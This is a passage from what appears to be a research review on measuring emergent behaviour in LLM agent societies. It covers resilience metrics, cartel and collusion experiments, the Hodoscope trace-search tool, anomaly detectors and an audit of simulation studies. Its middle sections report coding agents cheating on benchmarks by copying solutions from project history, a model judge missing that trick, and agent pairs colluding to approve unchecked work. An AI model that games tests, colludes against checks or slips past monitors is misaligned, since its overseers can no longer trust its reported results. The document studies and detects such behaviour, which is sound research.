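Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Values Matter*, use the size of the population as the good. If $N_t$ is the number of living agents at step $t$ and $N_0$ the number at the start, their main measure is

$$\mathrm{nAUP} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{N_t}{N_0},$$

the normalised area under the population curve. A value of 1 means that the population averaged its starting size. It can be higher, because agents can use their resources to create new ones.

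This average has the same weakness as the cooperative resilience score. For example, one town might have populations of 10, 8, 5 and 5 over four successive steps, and another 10, 4, 7 and 7. Both average 7 agents, which is 70% of their starting population, so both score 0.7. But only the second town recovers any of its population, after falling lower than the first.

The study's simulated town has 25 GPT-4o agents and three factories. Each agent uses about one unit of resources a day and starts with enough for about a week. Agents choose where to work, share what their factory produces, and can give each other resources, merge factories or attack. A successful attack kills the victim and transfers its resources to the attacker. The study's settings imply that if the agents spread out evenly, the factories produce only about 17 units a day while the agents use about 25. The town therefore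 starts with a shortage, and some agents will die unless they reorganise production.

Zhang and colleagues used a short prompt to tell agents to embrace or reject one of ten values from Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory. An agent that rejected benevolence, for example, was told to disregard the well-being of others. When every agent rejected benevolence or security, the population quickly collapsed. Emphasising power or stimulation kept the population low. Rejecting tradition caused a brief boom before the population settled, and conformity had almost no effect. Tests with a Mistral model showed similar patterns.

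The researchers also varied the share of agents with a given value and reported tipping points, where a small increase in that share has a large effect. It is uncertain where these points lie because the researchers ran each setting only three times. In the main text, the abrupt change occurs when around 25% of agents reject benevolence, while the appendix gives around 50% for benevolence in general.

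Four more indicators describe the community's condition. For the first, GPT-5 served as the judge and counted acts of cooperation, $C$, and betrayal, $B$.

| Indicator | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Social capital | Cooperation as a share of both kinds of act, $C/(C+B)$ | Ignores how often agents did either |
| Economic development | 1 minus the Gini coefficient of agents' cash, averaged over time | Can rise when the poorest agents die |
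| Information and communication | Share of living agents in the largest set whose members can all reach one another through messages, directly or indirectly | Ignores what the messages contain |
| Community competence | Total output divided by the number of living agents, averaged over time | Can rise when the population falls |

(The paper's formula for social capital looks more complicated, but it simplifies to the one in the table.)

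When more agents valued power, social capital fell from 0.9 to 0.7 and the communication indicator from 0.95 to 0.80, while output per agent rose. Output per agent may have risen only because the population was smaller, since each factory worker produces more when there are fewer of them. Emphasising tradition made agents more cooperative and equal but slightly reduced the population. A single measure of resilience would hide the fact that some outcomes improved while others worsened.

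None of these experiments included a sudden shock, so the population measure shows how well a town survives constant scarcity. Zhang and colleagues came closer to measuring resilience in another part of the study, where they started towns with between 3 and 33 agents and estimated both a high population at which a town is stable and a threshold below which it tends to collapse. The difference between the two is roughly the number of agents the town could lose and still recover. Carpenter and colleagues likewise define the resilience of a clear lake as its distance from the point at which it would turn murky.

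In towns without value prompts, the distance was 19 agents. It fell to 5.4 when half of the agents rejected benevolence, and rose to 21.4 when half rejected tradition. But a town that starts small differs from one that has just lost most of its members, where survivors may remember who attacked them. Removing agents partway through a run would be a better test.

### When a harmful order recovers

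Resilience is not always desirable. Carpenter and colleagues point out that polluted water supplies and dictatorships can be highly resilient. If a score measures only how well a group keeps what it had, any harmful arrangement that is hard to disrupt will score highly.

Fast recovery can be misleading for the same reason. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) models relations between humans and AI mathematically, without language-model agents. With its standard level of governance, the model recovered from shocks in 4 to 7.4 time units. Without governance, it also recovered quickly, but to a state with poor coexistence and a lot of conflict.

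A price cartel is a clear example of a harmful order, because its members profit at their customers' expense. If one firm cuts its price, the others may punish it with cuts of their own until cheating is no longer profitable. Tran and Yu trained small language models to set prices, then forced one firm in a pair to cut its price. Among pairs with the same high profits, some rivals matched the cut and others did nothing.

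A resilience score based on prices would be higher for pairs in which the other firm did not respond to the price cut, because only one firm's price fell. But cheating was profitable in those pairs, so a firm that noticed this might keep doing it. A cartel that scores higher after one brief price cut could therefore be easier to break up. Collusion is also harder to sustain when agents differ in patience or in their access to market data, according to *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026).

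Rehm's fishery shows how a group can survive by sacrificing some of its members. Rehm tried three changes in the harshest version: letting agents reason longer, giving the community a reserve of 100 units, and letting one agent pass laws without a majority.

| Lake that can feed only four agents | Runs without starvation | Average number of survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 2.5% | 0.45 |
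| Longer reasoning | 27.5% | 0.82 |
| Starting reserve | 27.5% | 1.40 |
| One ruler | 15% | 0.47 |

Groups with longer reasoning and groups with the reserve had the same success rate, but all eleven successful groups with longer reasoning expelled members. Ten of the eleven successful groups with the reserve kept all five agents by redistributing resources. The success rate does not reflect this difference because expelled agents do not count as having starved.

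Rule by one agent had a higher success rate than majority vote, but the difference could be due to chance ($p = 0.062$). Rulers also passed slightly fewer laws than majorities did, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of concentrated power. The average number of survivors was almost the same under both systems, so even a clear difference in success rate would be weak support for rule by one agent.

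Researchers should therefore report how good the recovered state is and who it leaves worse off, as well as how well the group recovered. For a cartel, that means including the prices customers pay. For the fishery, it means counting expelled agents as losses and reporting how the worst-off members fared. Researchers must also decide who belongs to the group. In the orchard, equality was slightly lower in groups that communicated, perhaps because players worked together to keep the greedy bot away from the apples. Whether that lower equality is a bad result depends on whether the bot's share should count.

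Measuring the resilience of a harmful social order can show which intervention would end it. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studied pairs of agents that had learned to approve each other's work without the full records that the rules required. Telling them that approval no longer earned a reward often made little difference, and in two of the three models tested, pairs kept approving work this way in at least 97% of rounds. The message channel had been too short for the full records. Once Cahyono removed that limit, the agents read the records and accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of faulty work.

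## Finding behaviour that nobody specified in advance

Cahyono could count how often agents approved work without the full records because the rules already stated which records the agents needed. Every measure described so far depends on a similar choice about what to measure, and by definition those choices leave out unanticipated behaviour. Emergence World's indicators, for example, did not cover the preparations for Lux, the resident who did not exist.

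When a trace is too long to read, researchers have to choose how to simplify it, but they can do this without deciding in advance what they will find.

### Checking for known patterns and searching for unknown ones

Most tools for analysing traces check for patterns that somebody has already described. Docent turns an investigator's question into a precise description of a behaviour and looks for matching passages. The UK AI Security Institute's Inspect Scout scans for listed problems such as a misconfigured environment. TerraLingua's observer model used a fixed list of tags.

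A model judge asked to flag anything suspicious can still miss a trick that its prompt doesn't describe. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) showed Claude Opus 4.6 an action from a coding test, in which an agent had listed a program's change history. The history contained the official solution, so the agent could copy it. The judge called the action "a routine investigation step", but flagged it immediately when the researchers described the trick. This was only one example, and a person who saw only that command might not have flagged it either.

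Zhong and colleagues built Hodoscope to search for unfamiliar behaviour. It directs a person to actions that are unusually common in one group of traces, and the person decides whether those actions are a problem.

### How Hodoscope works

The researcher first groups the traces, for example by model when several models took the same test. Hodoscope splits each trace into single actions, and a language model summarises each action in two lines, one for what the agent did and one for the apparent reason. Hodoscope prompts the model to leave out file names and other program-specific details, so two agents that search for a function in different programs should get nearly the same summary.

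An embedding model converts each summary into a list of 3,072 numbers. A second algorithm, t-SNE, uses these lists to place the summaries on a flat map, with similar ones close together. Hodoscope then estimates how densely each group's actions cover every part of the map. It does this by replacing each action with a small smooth hill and averaging the hills. For group $g$ out of $K$ groups, the density difference at a point $p$ is

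$$\Delta_g(p) = \hat{f}_g(p) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g' \neq g}\hat{f}_{g'}(p),$$

where $\hat{f}_g$ is the density of group $g$. The formula subtracts the average density of the other groups.

Suppose a small patch of the map contains 6% of one model's actions and 1% of each other model's. The difference over the whole patch is 5 percentage points, and the map shows it in red. If every model had 6% of its actions there, the difference would be zero. A patch with 30% of one model's actions and 25% of each other model's would also give a difference of 5 points, although the first behaviour is six times as common in that model as in the others and the second only 1.2 times. Density also depends on area, so actions that agents repeat in almost the same form stand out more than equally common actions scattered across the map.

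Finally, a person clicks on points in the red areas and reads the original actions. Hodoscope can also produce a ranked list that favours actions from distinctive areas but draws them from across the map, so that the reviewer does not read a series of near-copies.

### What it found among coding agents

Zhong and colleagues made their main discovery on Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code that the designers have removed from a software project. When they compared 15 models, the map showed a distinctive cluster of actions in which MiniMax-M2.5 browsed the project's history. The history still contained the removed code, and the agent had copied it. After the maintainers fixed the flaw, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and its running time rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds.

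Four other models each lost about 12.5 points. All the published scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests the test had 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 went from solving eight tasks to three, and the other four models each solved two fewer. Chance differences between runs could explain some of those smaller losses.

Hodoscope also found two known exploits. One was on SWE-bench, where the model iQuest had looked up future fixes in a program's history. The other was on ImpossibleBench, whose tasks agents can pass only by cheating. The table gives the average position of the first misbehaving action in the list that a reviewer would read.

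| Benchmark | Misbehaving share of the group's actions | Hodoscope | Hodoscope without comparing groups | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 17.3% | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| SWE-bench | 3.3% | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| ImpossibleBench | 1.1% | 4 | 62 | 91 |

Hodoscope reduced the reviewer's work by a factor of 6 to 23 compared with reading actions in random order. Comparing groups is the central idea of the method, but it made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench. On the other two benchmarks, starting with the densest parts of one group's map worked about as well.

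The figures also hold only if the reviewer recognises misbehaviour on sight. Zhong and colleagues identified it with fixed rules, such as counting any edit to a test file as misbehaviour, and their experiment with the model judge showed that a judge can fail to recognise it.

### From single actions to episodes

All three tests involved coding agents working alone. In a simulated society, the unit to analyse is often an exchange, such as a request and its answer, or an episode, a longer series of connected events. The welcome protocol and the letter to Lux were ordinary civic business, strange only because Lux did not exist. A joint attack like the one by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face may also be hard to recognise from any single agent's actions.

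To adapt Hodoscope, researchers would first need a rule for cutting a trace into episodes, such as grouping actions that involve the same agents or topic within a day. A window that is too short will separate the protocol from the letter, and one that is too long will mix the preparations with that week's thefts.

The summaries would have to change too. Hodoscope's prompt includes a warning against repeating unusual nouns. This is sensible when comparing software projects, but here it would remove the word "Lux". A summary of an episode should state who did what to whom and how the others responded. The summarising model would also need access to the world's records. Otherwise it would describe the preparations as a welcome for a new resident, and the map would place the preparations next to real welcomes.

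The comparison group determines what the search can find. Comparing Claude's town with Grok's would show differences between models. To find behaviour that comes from interaction, a better comparison would be the same agents living alone, as in Fadel and colleagues' experiment on opinions.

Several runs per group are also necessary, because thousands of actions from one town are not independent. If one agent invents a greeting and its neighbours copy it, the greeting will form a dense cluster that came from a single chance event. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), which recreates the setting of Emergence World with Grok agents, has a suitable public dataset of 79 main runs, with three or five for each condition, and 16 pilot runs.

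Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle, at least for small simulated towns. Zhong and colleagues spent about $35 analysing 11,855 actions. Nobody knows yet whether the method works on episodes. Researchers could test this by planting an odd custom in a few runs and checking whether colleagues who don't know about it can find it using the method.

### Scoring each action for how unusual it is

Researchers can also search with anomaly detectors, which score every action by how far it departs from normal. *MAADBENCH* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 detectors on teams of agents solving virtual escape rooms. Each room contains several puzzles, which the agents solve through steps such as reading a clue, doing a calculation and using a tool. Every step has a known correct answer, so a program can label each wrong action as an anomaly without a person or a model judge.

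Five models produced 5,200 traces. Ma and colleagues compared the detectors on a subset with 17,180 labelled actions, of which 19.68% were anomalous. The score in the table is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong action as more anomalous than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing would give 0.5.

| What the detector learns from | Detectors | Best score | No better than chance on this score |
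|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 7 | 0.60 | k-nearest neighbours, local outlier factor |
| Correct actions only | 6 | 0.70 | Autoencoder, TAM, BlindGuard |
| A few labelled errors | 8 | 0.80 | GGAD |
| Full labels | 4 | 0.88 | None |

The k-nearest-neighbours detector measures how far an action is from the actions most similar to it, which is also the idea behind Lehman and Stanley's novelty score. It scored 0.49, so this distance did not help identify wrong actions. Local outlier factor, which flags points in unusually sparse areas, scored 0.38 because it tended to rate correct actions as more anomalous than errors.

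BlindGuard's score of 0.42 is also striking because the method is meant to protect multi-agent systems from unknown attacks. But a wrong calculation is not an attack, so this may not be a fair test of it. The results for k-nearest neighbours and the autoencoder depend on the measure. Both beat chance on balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates for wrong and correct actions.

The detectors did particularly badly on planning errors, with an average score of 0.51 when an agent chose the wrong puzzle to work on. All of these errors occurred in puzzles that the team went on to solve. Depending on the model, between 7.7% and 30.4% of all failed actions occurred in puzzles that were eventually solved, so a record of solved puzzles would not reveal them.

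Supervised detectors did best, but they need labels, which an open-ended simulated town doesn't have. MAADBench tests whether a detector can find individual mistakes, so a high score would be little evidence that it could find a new custom, in which every action may be correct and sensible.

### Why rare is not the same as important

Errors made up almost a fifth of the actions in the escape rooms, so a detector that looks for rare actions would miss them. In other settings, rare actions, such as a strange remark that nobody answers, are too numerous in total for a reviewer to check.

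Zhong and colleagues' SWE-bench test shows that searching for outliers can work worse than checking actions in random order. They used HDBSCAN, a standard clustering method, to rank iQuest's actions by how poorly they fitted clusters of other models' actions. The first misbehaving action appeared at position 87 on average, compared with 29 in random order. iQuest's misbehaviour differed from what other models did, but it occurred regularly, whereas many of the most isolated actions were merely odd.

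Very common behaviour can matter too. If agents in every town voted with the majority regardless of what a proposal contained, Hodoscope's subtraction would cancel the pattern out. Mira's deciding vote for its own removal from the town also mattered, but it was a single action, too rare to form a cluster.

A more direct way to test an event's importance is to check whether it changes what happens next. Researchers could adapt Tran and Yu's method by copying a run just before the event and blocking the event in half of the copies. The event mattered if the two sets then differ by more than the usual drift between copies. Testing every action this way would take far too much computation, but testing a handful of candidates from a search is practical.

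### Recording predictions before the run

Whether a behaviour is unanticipated depends on what people expected, and they usually report their expectations afterwards. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes about evolving programs, defines surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from expectations. It treats surprise as part of the experimenter's subjective experience, and adds that hindsight bias can make it hard for anyone else to appreciate. Surprise also fades as a pattern becomes familiar. A dated forecast helps with both problems because it records what people expected at the time.

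Researchers studying single models have already used experts' expectations as evidence. They found that training a model on bad data from one narrow area, such as insecure code, could make it harmful in many other ways. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that a survey of experts before publication showed this result was highly unexpected.

Fukushima (2026), in *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, recorded a prediction about groups of 32 agents that judge whether a claim is true. Each agent reads messages from only some of the others. Fukushima first used 31,824 queries to measure how a single agent responds to different mixtures of messages. A theory based on those measurements and on who reads whom predicted that a group could no longer settle on the wrong answer once its agents read fewer than 6.4 sources on average.

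The prediction failed. Over 1,414 episodes, the correct side won less than half the time from every starting point, and only 28–45% of the time when three quarters of the agents began with the right answer. Fukushima traced the failure to the wording of the claims, which biased agents towards one answer before they had read any messages. The claims in the group experiment were biased further towards the wrong side than the average claim in the earlier measurements. The same theory reproduced the results once it included each claim's bias. This explanation came after the results, but the recorded threshold made the failure clear. A later test on a second model matched the predictions in 15 of 16 conditions.

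Other researchers have fixed forecasts in advance. In *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026), the researchers timestamped their forecasts and sealed them with a digital fingerprint before the first model response, then scored them on 192 episodes. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) makes blind predictions about whether the error of cheap substitutes for language-model agents shrinks, levels off or grows as the population gets larger.

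All these forecasts are about quantities that the researchers had already decided to measure. Extending the idea to open-ended worlds is a proposal, which none of these studies has tried. Before a run, several people who know the agents' instructions and tools would list possible outcomes and give each a probability, including one for "something else". After the run, people who had not seen the forecasts would describe what happened, and others would match the descriptions to the list. The surprisal of an outcome with forecast probability $p$ is

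$$s = -\log_2 p.$$

An outcome with a probability of 1 in 64 has a surprisal of 6 bits, the same as six heads in a row from a fair coin. *Statistical Compatibility, Refutational Information, and Acceptability* (2026) discusses this comparison and stresses that surprisal is always relative to an assumed model. In a simulation, a high value could therefore mean that the town behaved extraordinarily or that the forecasters predicted poorly.

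The raw surprisal also needs a baseline, because any detailed course of events is improbable. The natural baseline is the forecast's entropy, which is the surprisal the forecasters should expect on average. Suppose they give a 50% chance that every agent survives, 25% that only some do and 25% that none does. The expected surprisal is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 2 + 0.25 \times 2 = 1.5$ bits. If no agent survives, the surprisal is 2 bits, only half a bit more than expected.

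"Something else" needs a definition too, because any long simulation will include something that nobody listed. Forecasters could restrict it to events that involve at least three agents and last at least a day. If they gave such events a 10% chance, the preparations for Lux would score at least 3.3 bits, because Lux was only one of many possibilities within that 10%.

Language models could supply many forecasts cheaply. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025) provides some support for this. All five language models tested assigned lower probability to papers that a panel of 11 scientists had nominated as surprising. But the models scored the wording of papers; they did not forecast events. The papers appeared after the models' training had ended, and a model that forecasts a simulation should likewise have had no access to its results.

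Random noise scores highly on surprisal, as it does on novelty. *AutoDiscovery* (2025), a system for automated science, instead uses Bayesian surprise, which is the distance between beliefs before and after seeing a result. It estimates these beliefs by prompting a language model with the same yes-or-no question several times, then repeating the question after showing it the evidence. The preparations for Lux might change beliefs about how agents treat official records, while a burst of random letters from an agent would be improbable but would not change them.

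### From a discovery to a standing test

A discovered behaviour needs a name and a definition before anyone can count it. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) began with no hypothesis. The researchers gave agents no task, observed them and sorted their behaviour into three recurring patterns. For Lux, a definition might be "at least three agents act as if a resident exists who is not in the world's records". This describes what happened without assuming a motive, and a program can check part of it.

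A model judge could do the rest of the counting. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) advise checking the judge's judgements against people's on a representative sample, and repeating the check whenever the judge, the tasks or the agents' models change. Their report for the Gradient Institute in Australia, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, covers systems in which one organisation controls all the agents.

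Researchers can also add examples of the discovered behaviour to the judge's instructions, but this may make the judge less accurate. Zhong and colleagues gave four judges six examples of cheating that they had found with Hodoscope. The chance of ranking a cheating run above an honest one rose from 62% to 68% for GPT-4o-mini, but fell from 97% to 93% for GPT-5.4-mini. At a 5% false-alarm rate, GPT-5.4-mini caught 86% of cheating runs without the examples and 58% with them. The examples may have made it worse at detecting other ways of cheating. Researchers should therefore continue open-ended searches alongside any test based on past discoveries.

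Researchers should next look for the behaviour in new runs. The runs that led to the discovery should not count towards its frequency, because researchers noticed it where it was conspicuous. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, recommends committing publicly to the prompts, model versions, exclusion rules and judge's instructions before collecting data. Researchers would also declare which analyses test a hypothesis and which are exploratory, which would leave them free to look for surprises.

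Committing to a set-up in advance matters more with AI agents because researchers can so easily run the experiment again, changing the set-up until an effect appears. Vaccaro demonstrated this danger with anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it. Across 2,430 combinations of models, prompts and other settings, the results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction.

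A few new runs are weak evidence that a behaviour has gone away. A behaviour that occurs in 45% of runs still has a 5% chance of not appearing in any of five new runs. With 30 new runs, a behaviour that occurs in just under 10% of runs has the same chance of being missed. It may also be impossible to repeat the original runs exactly. *Guardrails Between Agents* used a newer Grok model because the one used in Emergence World was no longer available.

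New runs are most useful if they also vary the suspected cause. In the Lux case, researchers could make the town hall administrator report truthfully that it had failed to create the resident. If the preparations stopped, the false record would be the likely cause. If they continued, the agents would have a more general problem with checking whether something exists.

To judge whether the behaviour is harmful, Reid and colleagues distinguish a failure mode, which is a way the system can fail, from the risk, which also depends on how likely and how severe the failure is. They assess severity by asking how widely the effects spread, how fast they develop, whether they can be reversed and whether they trigger other failures. A correction could probably have ended the preparations for Lux, and there is no sign that anyone suffered. The same reliance on a false record could be expensive for a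 company whose agents wrongly believed that a supplier had passed its safety checks.

Reid and colleagues also suggest multiplying a failure rate from simulation by a safety factor to estimate the rate in real use. With a factor of 5, a failure in 2% of simulated runs has an estimated rate of 10% in real use. This makes the uncertainty explicit, but the size of the factor is a matter of judgement, and the estimate for a failure that never appeared in simulation is always zero. Multiplying the highest rate compatible with the data would be safer. Reid and colleagues recommend moving from simulations to isolated tests with realistic constraints, then to a limited pilot and finally to full use with monitoring. A standing test for the discovered behaviour can run at every stage.

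Existing tests cover some group failures much better than others. A survey of 32 papers on multi-agent evaluation found that 26 measured failures of coordination and only five measured collusion, all in party games such as Avalon and Werewolf. The survey relied mainly on one keyword search. Newer experiments, including those by Tran and Yu and by Cahyono, also study collusion in markets and workplaces. Still, the imbalance suggests that researchers have mostly tested what is easy to score.

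Another drawback of party games, which the survey also points out, is that players are supposed to deceive each other, so success shows that agents can collude, but not that they would do so unasked. A test built from a discovered behaviour can avoid this problem if it recreates the conditions in which the behaviour arose and does not tell the agents what the researchers are looking for.

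## Telling real emergence from an artefact of the design

A pattern can appear in every run of a simulation without having emerged from interaction. For example, ten agents instructed to distrust strangers will do so every time. Before researchers attribute a behaviour to interaction within the group, they have to rule out several more ordinary explanations, each of which needs its own check.

| What may really have happened | Example | Check |
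|---|---|---|
| The prompt asked for it | The prompt tells agents to show a bias, and they show it | Remove the instruction and run again |
| The model recognised a famous experiment | Agents act out the textbook result | Ask the model what the experiment is, or disguise it |
| The agents never really interacted | One agent reads that "ten others chose A" | See whether any agent's output reaches another agent |
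| All agents share one model's habits | Ten copies like the same letter | Question the agents separately, and change the model |
| The judge saw what it was told to look for | A model searching for conformity finds it | Hide the outcome, and mix in runs without interaction |
| One run was lucky | A striking story from a single town | Repeat the run and report every result |

Shared habits can look like a social convention. If each of ten copies of a model picks the letter M 95% of the time when prompted alone, all ten will pick M in about 60% of runs, even if they receive no information about each other.

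### An audit of 576 studies

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) checks how often published simulations leave such explanations open. It covers 576 studies from 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026. PIMMUR is an acronym for six requirements.

| Principle | What the study must do | Studies that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Give agents different backgrounds, values, personalities or roles | 85.4% |
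| Interaction | Let agents respond to one another, not to a summary the researcher wrote | 92.6% |
| Memory | Let agents keep and update what they have learned | 83.5% |
| Minimal-Control | Avoid instructions that steer agents towards the expected result | 46.7% (222 of 475) |
| Unawareness | Keep agents from working out what the experiment is about | 37.7% (179 of 475) |
| Realism | Compare the results with data about people, not only with a theory | 36.1% |

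About 525 studies (91.1%) failed at least one requirement, and 14 (2.4%) met all six. The remaining 37 or so failed none outright but left out information. The auditors needed the original prompts to check two of the requirements. Their percentages imply that they had usable prompts from 475 studies, although the text refers to all 576.

To test Unawareness, they gave each study's prompt to six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, then told each model to forget its instructions, try to recognise the experiment and name the social phenomenon under study. The models were right in about 1,860 of 2,850 guesses (65.2%). A study failed if at least three of the six guessed correctly.

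Asking a model to name the experiment is a leading question, because it reveals that somebody is studying a social phenomenon. A model that can name the experiment when asked may not recognise it while deciding whom to befriend, so 65.2% is better read as the share of cases where recognition is possible. The auditors report that older models recognised only 50.8% of the experiments in an earlier pilot with 39 papers, and they conclude that the problem grows as models improve. That is plausible, but the sample changed along with the models. Running old and new models on the same prompts would show whether the newer models recognise more.

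To test Minimal-Control, the auditors gave the same six models each prompt and the result the study was looking for, and asked whether the prompt steered agents towards that result. The models flagged 50.6% of the cases. This figure is much less reliable than it looks, because GPT-5.6 passed 28% of the prompts and Gemini 3.7 Flash passed 73% of the same prompts. On 33 simulations that people also judged, even the best two models agreed only moderately with the human verdicts. Models tended to treat a personality trait as steering, whereas people accepted it as a way to make agents differ.

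Both problems vary widely between fields. At least half the models recognised 67 of the 81 strategic games with usable prompts. Among open-ended agent societies, the kind of simulation closest to Smallville or Emergence World, they recognised only one of eight but flagged five for steering. That sample is tiny, but the result fits what happened in Emergence World, where there was no textbook experiment to recognise but the tool descriptions suggested who might commit arson.

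The headline figure of 91.1% also includes some studies judged against a standard that they had no reason to meet. The paper exempts research that tests whether a collective of machines behaves in a certain way without claiming that it resembles a human one. But its screening rules admitted any study of social behaviour among interacting models, whether or not the study made claims about people. Some of the 525 failures may therefore reflect only a missing comparison with human data.

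### Five experiments run again

A flawed design can still produce a correct result, so the auditors reproduced five experiments and then ran them again with the flaws removed. They chose experiments that had public code and had failed Minimal-Control or Unawareness, so the five are not typical of the field.

| Experiment | What the auditors changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of fake news | Removed an instruction to show confirmation bias | Believers fell from 56% to 33% of agents |
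| Social balance | Hid the labels "friend" and "enemy", so agents had to infer them from conversation | Balanced groups of three fell from 60.7% to 34.4% |
| Telephone game | Removed an instruction to pass on the message "as accurately as possible" | Messages lost their meaning faster |
| Herd effect | Replaced a count of other agents' answers with a discussion | Agents changed their answers less; in the original, the odds of a change were 1.54 times as high |
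| Growth of a social network | Replaced a list of everyone's number of friends with one-to-one conversations | A few agents still collected very many friends |

The results are weaker than the abstract's claim that such phenomena "often vanish or reverse" under better conditions. A third of the agents still believed the fake news, and herding disappeared only in some settings. (The published p-value for the fake-news result, 0.011, does not match the test statistic beside it, which would give a value below 0.001. The drop is clear either way.) In the telephone game, the message decayed more, and the agents' accuracy disappeared. The auditors add that their agents did not differ significantly from agents who had been told to be inaccurate ($p = 0.079$). But judging by the published coefficients, that gap was about four times as large as the gap from the original experiment, and it missed significance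 only because it was measured less precisely.

The social balance result can't be interpreted without a chance level. Under the theory, which goes back to the psychologist Fritz Heider, three agents are balanced if all are friends, if all are enemies, or if two friends share an enemy. They are unbalanced only if one agent's two friends are enemies of each other. If a coin toss decided whether each pair were friends or enemies, five of the eight possible combinations would be balanced, or 62.5%. By that standard, the original experiment showed no tendency towards balance, and the redesigned agents were balanced less often than chance. If each agent instead has its own opinion of the other two, and balance requires both members of every pair to agree, the chance level is only 5 in 64, or about 8%, and both versions would be far above it.

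The transcripts are more useful than the percentages here. In the original set-up, agents often cited Heider's theory in their reasoning while deciding how to treat each other. This is direct evidence that they recognised the theory, and much better evidence than a correct answer to a leading question. In the redesigned version, an agent with two friends who disliked each other usually noticed the conflict and kept both friendships, a consistent social habit that differs from the one Heider's theory predicts.

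The auditors also tried their changes to this experiment step by step. Letting the agents talk to each other made almost no difference on its own. The share of balanced groups fell by 14 percentage points when agents had diverse profiles and by 26 when the prompt no longer revealed the theory.

Some of the redesigns changed more than the flaw they were meant to fix. An agent that reads how many others chose A knows exactly what the majority thinks, while an agent in a discussion has to work it out. The agents may have herded less only because the majority view was harder to identify, and people would probably herd less in that situation too. The auditors could check this by asking the agents, after the discussion, which answer they thought was most popular.

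The network experiment is the best evidence in the set for a real group effect. In the original, agents could see how many friends everybody had, so a model trained on text describing the theory could pick the most popular agents. The auditors removed this information and the lopsided pattern remained. But they used 300 agents instead of 2,500, and the comparison between the two versions is too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference.

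### Does recognising the game explain the result?

The most detailed debate about whether models recognise an experiment concerns the naming game, in which populations of agents settle on a shared letter. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, gave the game's instructions to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the set-up resembled any theory. Most identified a coordination game and gave repeating a successful move as the best strategy. Many also predicted that the players would converge. The agents could therefore be reproducing published findings. Barrie and Törnberg also object that the program itself cut an agent's list of names down to the last successful one after every match, which makes the agent's reuse of that name trivial.

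The original experimenters responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025). Agents in the game keep meeting new partners, but every model they asked answered that it was facing a single opponent. If agents had followed the textbook advice and stuck to their first success, one pair would have kept F and another J, and the population would not have agreed. The textbook advice also does not specify which letter should win. A small committed minority could overturn a settled convention, and some populations of Llama 3.1 70B switched to another letter without any such minority. Agents reciting a known solution would not be expected to produce either result.

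The reply is convincing about which letter becomes the convention and how conventions change. It is less convincing about agreement itself, since the rule that trims the list favours repetition. But agreement can still be emergent even if the models recognise the game. Luc Steels's agents in the 1990s followed a hand-written rule, and their shared vocabulary still came from interaction. Recognising the game would mainly weaken the claim that language models behave as people would.

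Flint Ashery and colleagues put most weight on "collective bias", where agents that show no preference when tested alone form populations that favour one option. Testing agents alone is the right kind of control, but its strength depends on what the test includes. A model could be neutral at the start and still lean towards the letter M once its history holds one success with each letter. Testing single agents on made-up histories would show whether the bias was already present in how they respond to experience, with the group only amplifying it.

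### Agents that take turns

La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, argue that many systems called multi-agent lack features that researchers on multi-agent systems have studied since the 1980s. A fixed workflow often determines which agent acts when, and the environment is usually just text in a prompt. Some teams amount to a majority vote among models that could have worked separately. They found only 22 works that model or discuss agents acting at their own pace instead of in turn, while one public list of the literature contains more than 1,400 papers.

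This is consistent with the audit, in which 92.6% of studies passed on Interaction, because the audit only requires that one agent's output influence another agent, which happens in any group chat. That influence makes a group effect possible, but the effect may still come from the fixed order of turns. If the same agent always speaks first and its opinion usually wins, speaking first may matter more than anything it said. Shuffling the order between runs would test this with little extra work.

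La Malfa and colleagues also reviewed more than 60 papers that mention emergent behaviour. Only a few defined a measure of it, and most described whatever the researchers found notable. La Malfa and colleagues discuss the counterargument that biologists, too, recognised flocks and ant colonies by observation. That argument supports using description to discover behaviour, but a claim that interaction caused the behaviour needs a comparison.

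### Formatting, models and repeated runs

A prompt can determine the outcome even when it doesn't steer the agents. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Every agent had the same persona, a strategic player who wants as many points as possible. The researchers changed only the layout of the persona description, from a paragraph to a bullet list or a table.

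| Model | Gap in cooperation caused by the layout |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 77 percentage points |
| GPT-5.2 | 76 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 36 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | about 1 point |

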